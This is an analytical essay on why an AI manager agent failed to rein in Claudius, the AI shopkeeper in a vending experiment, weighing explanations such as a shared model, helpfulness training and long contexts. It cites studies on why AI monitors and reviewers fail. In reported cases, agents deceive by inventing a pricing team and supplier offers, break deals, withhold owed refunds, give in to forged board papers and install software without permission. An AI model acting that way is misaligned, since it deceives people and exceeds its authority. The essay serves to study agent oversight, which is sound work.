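The video sounds more positive, because a speaker says the business stabilised after the new agents arrived and the architecture changed. But the speaker does not single out Seymour Cash, and the new agents also included Clothius, the merchandise agent. Learning Library's summary says the supervisory agent improved anomaly detection, but nobody in the transcript says this.

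### The question that ended the Happy Hour

Andon Labs found that its staff and well-meaning customers could correct an agent by reminding it of its profit goal and asking whether its plan was feasible. The company calls this an effective counterweight to the constant flow of exploitative requests.

Its example is the $1 Happy Hour, in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. When another customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu, the agent agreed to sell one for $1 and added it to a bill that already contained a $10 bundle and three tungsten cubes, bringing the total to $14.

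The agent also rated its customers, after one of them asked it to include scores for trust and business in every message. Andon Labs thought the agent gave far more weight to these scores than to profit. For business, it gave the buyer of the Cybertruck 6 out of 10 and the buyer of the $50,000 in credit 10.

Then someone asked the agent whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent sent Andon Labs an urgent message that put the cost of the goods at about $493,345 and the revenue at $40. It asked whether to revise some of the pending orders and eventually cancelled orders from the promotion.

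It still misunderstood part of the situation. The message described the customer's $1,000 as a major injection of cash and warned that the shop might go bankrupt without it, but the agent had let this customer pay the $1,000 bill with the credit itself. Andon Labs does not specify whether the cancellations included the credit.

The question also came early enough to help. The agent had promised a Cybertruck, but it could still back out because Andon Labs required a human to complete each purchase. A reminder about profit would not recover a tungsten cube that a customer had already taken for free.

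The person who asked did not need any authority over the agent. In its message, the agent mentions a warning from Craig, whom it calls a trusted advisor and who was probably a customer. Seymour Cash had formal power over every financial decision but still approved most of the leniency Claudius asked for.

The question also differed from those Seymour Cash usually faced. Backlund describes Claudius bringing the manager one customer's difficult situation at a time. A single exception rarely looks ruinous, but asking whether a whole promotion is viable encourages the agent to add up the costs. A manager could ask this every week, but no published message shows Seymour Cash asking Claudius for the total cost of its exceptions.

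Andon Labs' report does not state whether the Happy Hour agent had an AI manager. The agent took its problem to Andon Labs, and the excerpts do not mention a chief executive, so it may well have worked alone. The case therefore shows that a question from a human can stop a costly mistake, but it does not show that a human succeeded where an AI manager had failed.

In another case in the report, a customer who claimed to have a budget of $1 million asked an agent for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. A human reviewer blocked the email. The agent had signed it "Operations Agent" for Vendings and Stuff, the name Claudius chose for Anthropic's shop. Andon Labs describes operations agents only in its deployment with a chief executive, so the email may have come from that deployment. If it did, the chief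 executive either never saw the email or did not stop it.

Human reminders had weaknesses too. Claudius had brought back its discount codes within days of agreeing to end them. Andon Labs published one example of a reminder that worked but gave no count of those that failed. As of August 2025, regular human intervention had not made any of Andon Labs' agents meaningfully profitable.

General reminders may also be weaker than pointed questions. Andon Labs sent its models a scheduled daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions, to reveal what the agents were trying to do. It does not report whether the messages improved their decisions. If the Happy Hour agent received them, they did not stop it from offering a truck for $1.

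### A separate job for Clothius

Anthropic considers Clothius a more successful addition than the manager. Petersson told Latent Space that merchandise was one of the most common customer requests, and Clothius had its own tools for placing images on objects. Its bestseller was an Anthropic-branded stress ball.

Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit. The main exception was a Vendings and Stuff hat, which the shop sold very cheaply for reasons Anthropic could not work out. Clothius even made money on some types of tungsten cube, the product behind Claudius's worst losses in phase one. That became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself.

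Anthropic thinks Clothius did well partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. Clothius let customers buy T-shirts they could not have bought before, so it added something to the shop even if it agreed with everything Claudius said. The manager gave a second opinion on decisions Claudius had already considered, so it was useful only when it disagreed and was right. When it agreed, the decision stayed the same and the shop paid for the extra messages.

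Mistakes in merchandise are also easier to notice. A customer can see that a shirt has the wrong picture and complain, but has no reason to report a refund they did not deserve.

The products may explain some of the difference. Customers can look up the price of a can of soda and argue about it, but they have no supermarket price to compare for an Anthropic stress ball. Custom goods might have been profitable whichever agent sold them. Andon Labs could have tested this by giving the design tools to one of Claudius's parallel branches. When an interviewer asked how to decide between a dedicated agent and another copy of an existing one, Backlund said Andon Labs had explored such questions too little.

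### The manager's new work in 2026

By June 2026, Seymour Cash also had its own job. The agents were running on the latest Sonnet model, and Backlund said they had divided the work "quite nicely". Seymour Cash handled new projects, such as a proposed mystery box, while Claudius handled the daily requests and now quoted more sensible prices for them.

He did not say whether Andon Labs assigned these roles or the agents arrived at them on their own, and he gave no figures for the new arrangement. Petersson, whose company builds such businesses, told Lichtenberg the same month that he did not think humans could do much better at running the shop.

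The new division of work did not prevent every mix-up. The purchase that Claudius completed before reading the manager's order to stop happened only a couple of weeks before the interview. By then the agents could order from Amazon themselves by operating a computer, and they had been discussing which of them should buy the item. Seymour Cash had announced that it had full control of the situation, and afterwards it told Claudius they would have to talk about its job later.

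Backlund does not mention a second order, but if Claudius had finished a little later, Seymour Cash could easily have bought the item as well. A stricter or wiser manager would have had the same problem, because a Slack message cannot stop a purchase if the buyer has not read it. A shared list would prevent this kind of mistake if agents had to claim an item on it before opening the checkout. Claudius would have claimed the item first, and Seymour Cash would have seen the claim before trying to take over.

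## Why the manager did not correct the shopkeeper: the explanations compared

Seymour Cash, the AI manager, is known to have ended one expensive error, the first giveaway in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. It approved or added to the error in most other cases. The table leaves out the vote on the manager's name because Claudius had no manager at the time.

| Error | What the manager did | Who or what stopped it |
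|---|---|---|
| Unwise discounts and free items | Refused some and approved others | Partly the manager, along with better prompts and bored customers |
| Generous refunds and store credits | Approved them, so that refunds tripled and credits doubled | Nobody, as far as anyone has reported |
| Onion price contract | Approved it and wrote the terms | An employee |
| Security job at $10 an hour | Apparently never heard about it | An employee |
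| $500 a month from gym cards | Repeated the claim in stronger words | Unknown |
| Panic over late refunds | Made the error itself | Unknown |
| Overnight talk of "4 continents" | Started the claim, which Claudius enlarged | Anthropic, with firmer prompts |
| First newsroom giveaway | Ended it | The manager |
| Forged board papers | Told Claudius to resist, then gave in | Nobody before the trial ended |

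The chief executive in the gym card and late refund cases was probably Seymour Cash, although Andon Labs does not name it.

Anthropic and Andon Labs blame the two agents' shared model, their training as helpful assistants, and their long conversations. The published evidence also points to missing records, gaps in the manager's targets, and responsibility that neither agent fully took on. Several of these explanations could be true at once. Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss before it had a manager, so each explanation has to account for why the manager missed Claudius's mistakes, not just why Claudius made them. Each also has to be consistent with the fact that the manager ended a giveaway and refused a hundred or more requests.

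### The same model in both jobs

Anthropic wrote that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots, and that this made sense because both agents ran on the same model. A speaker in the company's video, which Learning Library transcribed, suggested that Claude as chief executive and Claude as store manager were "just too similar".

A second checker helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Suppose Claudius and the manager each misjudge one request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both misjudge the same request only one time in a hundred. If they always misjudge the same requests, the manager catches none of Claudius's mistakes, and one request in ten still goes wrong.

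When two language models both miss a question, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

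Shared errors also distort one model's judgment of another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. To compare the models' mistakes, they built on an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities the models gave each option.

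All nine judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, one large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). The bias remained after Goel and colleagues accounted for each model's accuracy.

The closest match to the shop is a test in which models checked their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model judged its own wrong answers and the other models' without knowing who had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

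Every check took place in a fresh context, so the models had not influenced each other through earlier conversation. This supports Anthropic's explanation independently of the agents' long conversations. But a question about a medical image has a right answer, while whether to give an unhappy customer a discount may be a matter of judgment.

The manager did have a different prompt from Claudius, but research on panels of AI judges suggests that this adds little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, reports that judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. It estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

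n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Two judges from one family are worth 2 / 1.53, or about 1.3 votes, and two from different families about 1.5. A new prompt was worth much less than a new family.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten were worth 3.51. The second study included two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A manager built on another company's model would therefore probably have helped, but it would still have shared some of Claudius's blind spots.

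The shared model explains the onion contract well, since neither agent saw a problem with it. It also fits the manager's clearest success. Claudius started the first newsroom giveaway while running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the manager that ended the giveaway arrived with Sonnet 4.5, so the manager was undoing an older model's mistake. But Claudius might have ended the giveaway itself after its own upgrade.

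Blind spots do not explain the response to the forged board papers well, because Claudius and the manager both recognised the papers as a probable fraud and gave in anyway.

Some of the manager's approvals may also reflect a general leniency in AI checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research, cites a test on mathematics problems in which a model had a false-positive rate of 33.6% (accepting wrong answers) and a false-negative rate of 16.2% (rejecting right ones). But a specialised checker in the same survey had a false-positive rate of only 2% and rejected 39.2% of correct answers. A manager that strict would have refused many customers who were owed a refund.

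The obvious test is to give the manager's job to another company's model and keep everything else the same. *ReplayRCA* (2026) offers a possible design. It compared five AI supervisors on the same 87 agent runs and scored each on the damage it prevented, minus a penalty for interruptions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest, with 29.1 and 27.5 points. They also wrote the most reasoning, about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens per check, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

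Andon Labs could similarly give several models the roughly 900 requests that Claudius sent to Seymour Cash. Each model would need to use about the same amount of reasoning, because otherwise a better result might come from longer reasoning rather than from the change of model.

### Training as a helpful assistant

In its second report, Anthropic again suspected that helpfulness training caused many of the problems, and it compared the agents' business decisions to those of a friend who just wants to be nice. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs largely agrees and thinks the effects of this training persisted despite the manager's profit-first prompt.

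The person Claudius tried to please was usually a customer. The manager heard mostly from Claudius, so a manager with the same training would tend to please Claudius. Adding a manager would then repeat the problem, not solve it. This explanation matches Axel Backlund's description of how Claudius talked the manager into exceptions.

The problem extends beyond Claude. Andon Labs had used six language models in its machines by August 2025 and called all its agents "very sycophantic", meaning too eager to please. Petersson asked an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b who made sure that prices were fair. The agent described a nonexistent pricing team with four roles. When he asked for the members' names, it wrote in its private reasoning that it had none and should not make up real ones, but then gave him four invented names.

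A manager built on that model would have had a different developer and training data from Claudius, but it might still have said yes to nearly everything. Changing the manager's model should therefore help less if helpfulness training caused the failure than if the shared model did.

Andon Labs' July 2026 simulation is the best evidence on the other side. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year, each instructed to make more money than the others. They could email one another under human pseudonyms and had an email address for their management.

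According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, Sol proposed that everyone charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it, reasoning that Sol had competed and not committed fraud. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to management and asked for a fine or disqualification.

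Opus 5 became much more ruthless after that. Across all the runs, it broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It invented competitors' offers when negotiating with suppliers. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, and in one run it reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

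A Claude model with a profit goal can therefore be very stingy with refunds, unlike Seymour Cash. This counts against any claim that helpfulness training always overrides a profit goal. But Opus 5 came out about a year after the models that ran the shop, and Petersson was explaining the behavior of those earlier models. He told Latent Space that models of that time were "super trained to be assistants" and that newer ones had changed.

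The simulation is weaker evidence about how Opus 5 would manage another agent. Opus 5 had no subordinate or real customers in it, and breaking a pact with a rival is a different decision from refusing a colleague who vouches for someone. The management address sent the same automatic reply to every message and never intervened, so the simulation doesn't show how an AI manager would have handled Sol's complaint.

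Opus 5's stinginess would also have been a fault in a manager, because some customers are owed refunds. Nor was it necessary for winning, since TechRepublic reports that Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. TechRepublic's article and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both link Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 to the competition, but Andon Labs lists that figure for Opus 5 running a machine alone.

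The next version of Claude Opus, Opus 5.5, behaved differently again. It did not collude with its rivals but did deceive suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). On its own, it made an average of $9,235, less than Opus 5. A shop that relied on its model's character to keep the manager strict would have to check that character again after every upgrade.

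Prompts can restrain a trained habit, at least when they name it. Anthropic stopped most of the overnight talk with firmer prompts. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI models that manage other AIs, a clear instruction not to coerce subordinates reduced the worst behavior in every model tested, according to TechRepublic. Seymour Cash's instruction to be "super capitalistic" was much vaguer. A rule against granting exceptions for personal hardship might have worked better, though customers would probably have found other stories to justify exceptions.

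Helpfulness training could explain the roughly 800 approvals and the free goods in the newsroom. It explains much less about the panic over late refunds, in which the manager's reasoning showed alarm and no particular generosity. Andon Labs could test the explanation by giving the manager the same requests both as friendly messages from Claudius and as unsigned spreadsheet entries. If the manager approved far fewer of the spreadsheet entries, a wish to please Claudius would be a likely reason.

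### Long conversations and full context windows

Petersson also suggested how training could override a prompt over time. When two agents write to each other for hours, he said, their context fills with their own words instead of outside information, and they converge on what they are "deep down".

The prompt stays in the context, but it makes up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. A 500-word prompt is a third of the text when the conversation is 1,000 words long, and only 1% when it reaches 49,500 words. Models do not weigh text by length alone, so this is only a rough picture of how the manager's rules might lose influence.

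Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Stern a related explanation for the forged board papers. In her article, which To Vima republished, they suggest that Claudius's context window filled up with instructions, conversations and history, making it easier for Claudius to lose track of its goals and guardrails. Their explanation is about Claudius, but the manager had the authority to reject the papers. Neither company has published how full either agent's context was.

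The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the amount of text is the problem, a long conversation with a customer should be as harmful as one with another agent. This fits the case of the reporter who sent Claudius more than 140 messages about a Soviet vending machine and succeeded when Claudius had no manager to talk to. If the agents' own words are the problem, conversations between agents should go wrong more often. This fits the overnight chats and Andon Labs' finding that its agents used their most grandiose language with each other.

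In the Vending-Bench run where a model complained to the FBI, its messages became more desperate. Petersson said the simulation used a sliding window, which drops the oldest text as new text comes in. Once the window was full, the amount of text in it stayed about the same, so a growing amount of text doesn't explain the change. The repeated charge is a more likely cause.

Long conversations are a good explanation for why Seymour Cash gradually came to accept exceptions. They are a weaker explanation for the onion contract, where the manager's published answer was already enthusiastic, and for the gym cards, where the excerpt has only one message from each agent. Both answers could have followed hours of other conversation, but neither company has published what came before them.

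The companies could check this in records they already have by comparing the manager's approval rates for requests early and late in a conversation. If it approved 60% of first requests and 95% of tenth requests, that would be good evidence for Petersson's view. But Claudius might have brought the easiest cases last, which would also raise the later rate. A better test would be to clear the manager's context at random times and see whether it became stricter.

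An agent's refusal could also stay in force after the conversation ends. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026), a study of an agent that exceeded its authority after reading ordinary content, recommends storing earlier refusals as rules that the software enforces. In the newsroom, Seymour Cash told Claudius not to accept orders based on the forged notes, but only in a Slack message. If that instruction had locked the shop's prices until Andon Labs unlocked them, the manager could have changed its mind without giving everything away.

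### A manager that relied on Claudius's account

Seymour Cash may also have approved bad requests because its only account of what had happened came from Claudius. This is an inference from Backlund's description of the exceptions and from the lack of any published case in which the manager checked a customer's story. Neither company has proposed it.

Agents that supervise other agents often have this problem. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), a paper about teams of AI agents, points out that a parent agent that gathers its subordinates' work "cannot detect conflicts it cannot see". If Claudius wrongly reported that a parcel had never arrived, the manager would have needed the delivery record to discover the error.

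Even a strict manager helps little without records. Suppose 30 of 100 refund requests are based on false stories and the manager cannot tell which. If it refuses 30 at random, it will on average refuse nine false requests and 21 honest ones. A stricter prompt would lead to more refusals, but not more accurate ones.

Independent access to the facts helped in the case described in *Ambient Persuasion*. A second agent reviewed the system the next morning and removed a software package that the first agent had installed without permission. It missed a corrupted registry and 107 unauthorised directories, which were found only days later in a forensic review. The second agent ran on a different model, had not seen the content that misled the first agent, and reviewed the system at a later time, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered most.

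Missing records can't have been the manager's only problem. In the newsroom, Claudius gave it an accurate report that called the board notes an apparent fraud, and the manager still gave in. In the onion case, the manager had supplier prices and answered the engineer directly. It also had at least some of the shop's figures, since it quoted revenue in its messages.

This explanation is strongest for refunds and hardship discounts, where the decision depends on what happened to one customer. Andon Labs could test it by requiring the manager to look up the order before approving a refund. If approvals fell mainly among requests that the records contradicted, the manager had lacked information. If approvals stayed the same, the manager was lenient even when it had the facts.

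### Targets that left refunds and credits open

The manager's known targets covered sales, revenue and margins but set no limit on refunds or store credits. Both increased after the manager arrived, while discounts and free items fell.

Anthropic reports that refunds and credits took the place of discounts but does not attribute this to the targets, so this explanation is also an inference. It seems to fit the published percentages better than explanations based on the agents' character do. A gap in the targets would shift generosity to whatever nobody was measuring, whereas a general wish to please would increase generosity of every kind.

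In its simulation, Opus 5 was scored on the money it had at the end of the year, so every refund lowered its score, and it paid almost none. At Anthropic's shop, a refund need not have affected either target, the number of items sold or the margin on a sale, and refunds tripled. Both results would be expected if agents focus on their targets and give little attention to what the targets leave out. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and customers were different.

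Gaps in the manager's targets may also explain the onion contract, which fell outside the margin rule too. But they do not explain why the manager made so many exceptions to rules that did apply. The approval rule covered all financial decisions, including refunds, and the manager approved most requests. The explanation fits the forged board papers worst, since giving away the whole stock plainly conflicted with every target the manager had.

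Payment in advance may also account for part of the increase in refunds. Andon Labs could tell the two explanations apart by giving the manager a target for refunds the shop did not owe, such as no more than 2% of revenue. If those refunds fell and free replacements rose, what the manager's targets left out would have been a large part of the problem.

### Responsibility spread across a team

People in groups sometimes fail to act because each assumes someone else will, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this in teams of Claude models, but nobody has shown that it happened in the shop.

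In their first task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less.

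The agents had to choose between safety and cost because nobody could meet both goals. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients. With the other 73 discharged, the total would be $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same model, and usually ran each combination about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

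To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the danger to patients, and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each improvement over the ordinary team these three behaviors could explain.

| Arrangement | Improvement over the ordinary team, in points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
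|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The improvement from the group chat was not statistically significant. The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped by making the coders more cautious rather than by making them check more. Only the lead and the document together worked reliably across the models.

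Review by another agent did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. They tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and a project manager who reviewed the work. The project manager's role is the closest to Seymour Cash's, and the failure of its reviews suggests that an approval step can be ineffective even when nobody is trying to trick the agents.

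The other tasks gave weaker support. When the agents built a news recommender, the team's version surfaced more misinformation than the single agent's, by only three points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 with the other models. Testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of that gap only with Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams running on Opus 4.1 did clearly worse on ethics than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead did better than the single agent.

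Claudius's offer of a security job looks like diffusion of responsibility, since Claudius mentioned the manager's approval only when someone objected. The onion contract could be another example, with Claudius leaving the judgment to the manager and the manager leaving the checks for later.

The single agent in the study did better than the teams, but Claudius had lost money and given things away when it ran the shop alone. Spreading responsibility can therefore explain only why adding a second agent helped so little, not the errors Claudius was already making.

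Seymour Cash's assigned role also resembled that of the safety lead who helped. It was responsible for the shop's long-term health and had authority over every financial decision. The difference may be that the safety lead could examine and repair the whole program, whereas Seymour Cash mostly ruled on the requests that Claudius brought to it. The roles would have been more similar if Seymour Cash had audited the week's refunds and reversed bad prices itself.

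Andon Labs could use the shop's logs to test whether Claudius became less careful once it had a manager. They could count how often Claudius looked up a cost or an order before asking for an exception, and compare periods with and without Seymour Cash. Fewer checks under the manager would suggest that Claudius was leaving that work to Seymour Cash, provided the model and the tools had stayed the same.

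### Ranking the explanations

Helpfulness training is the explanation with the most support. Both companies hold this view, Andon Labs saw the same eagerness to please in models from different developers, and it explains why the manager so often erred on the side of generosity. Opus 5's behavior shows that a profit goal can overcome this training in a newer model, but not that the prompt did so in the models that ran the shop.

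The explanation that the manager and the shopkeeper shared a model is a close second. It has by far the best experimental evidence, especially the finding that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. It ranks lower because it explains why the two agents agreed but not why they agreed on leniency, and because the manager refused more than a hundred requests despite sharing the shopkeeper's model.

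Long conversations rank third as an explanation. They fit both the gradual exceptions and the overnight talk, but the evidence is largely the founders' impressions. The gap in the targets ranks fourth because, although it may well be the best explanation for the rise in refunds and credits, it explains little else. Reliance on Claudius's account is a plausible explanation for the same requests but has less direct evidence. Diffusion of responsibility ranks last. A careful experiment supports it, but the shop had given one agent clear authority, and that agent still approved most of what it saw.

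The ranking of the first two explanations could easily change, because no published trial of this shop used a manager built on a different model. Giving another company's model Seymour Cash's prompt and the same requests would help show which explanation matters more. If that model also approved about 89% of the requests, the shared model would look much less important. If it approved half as many, Anthropic could have fixed much of the problem by using a different model as the manager.
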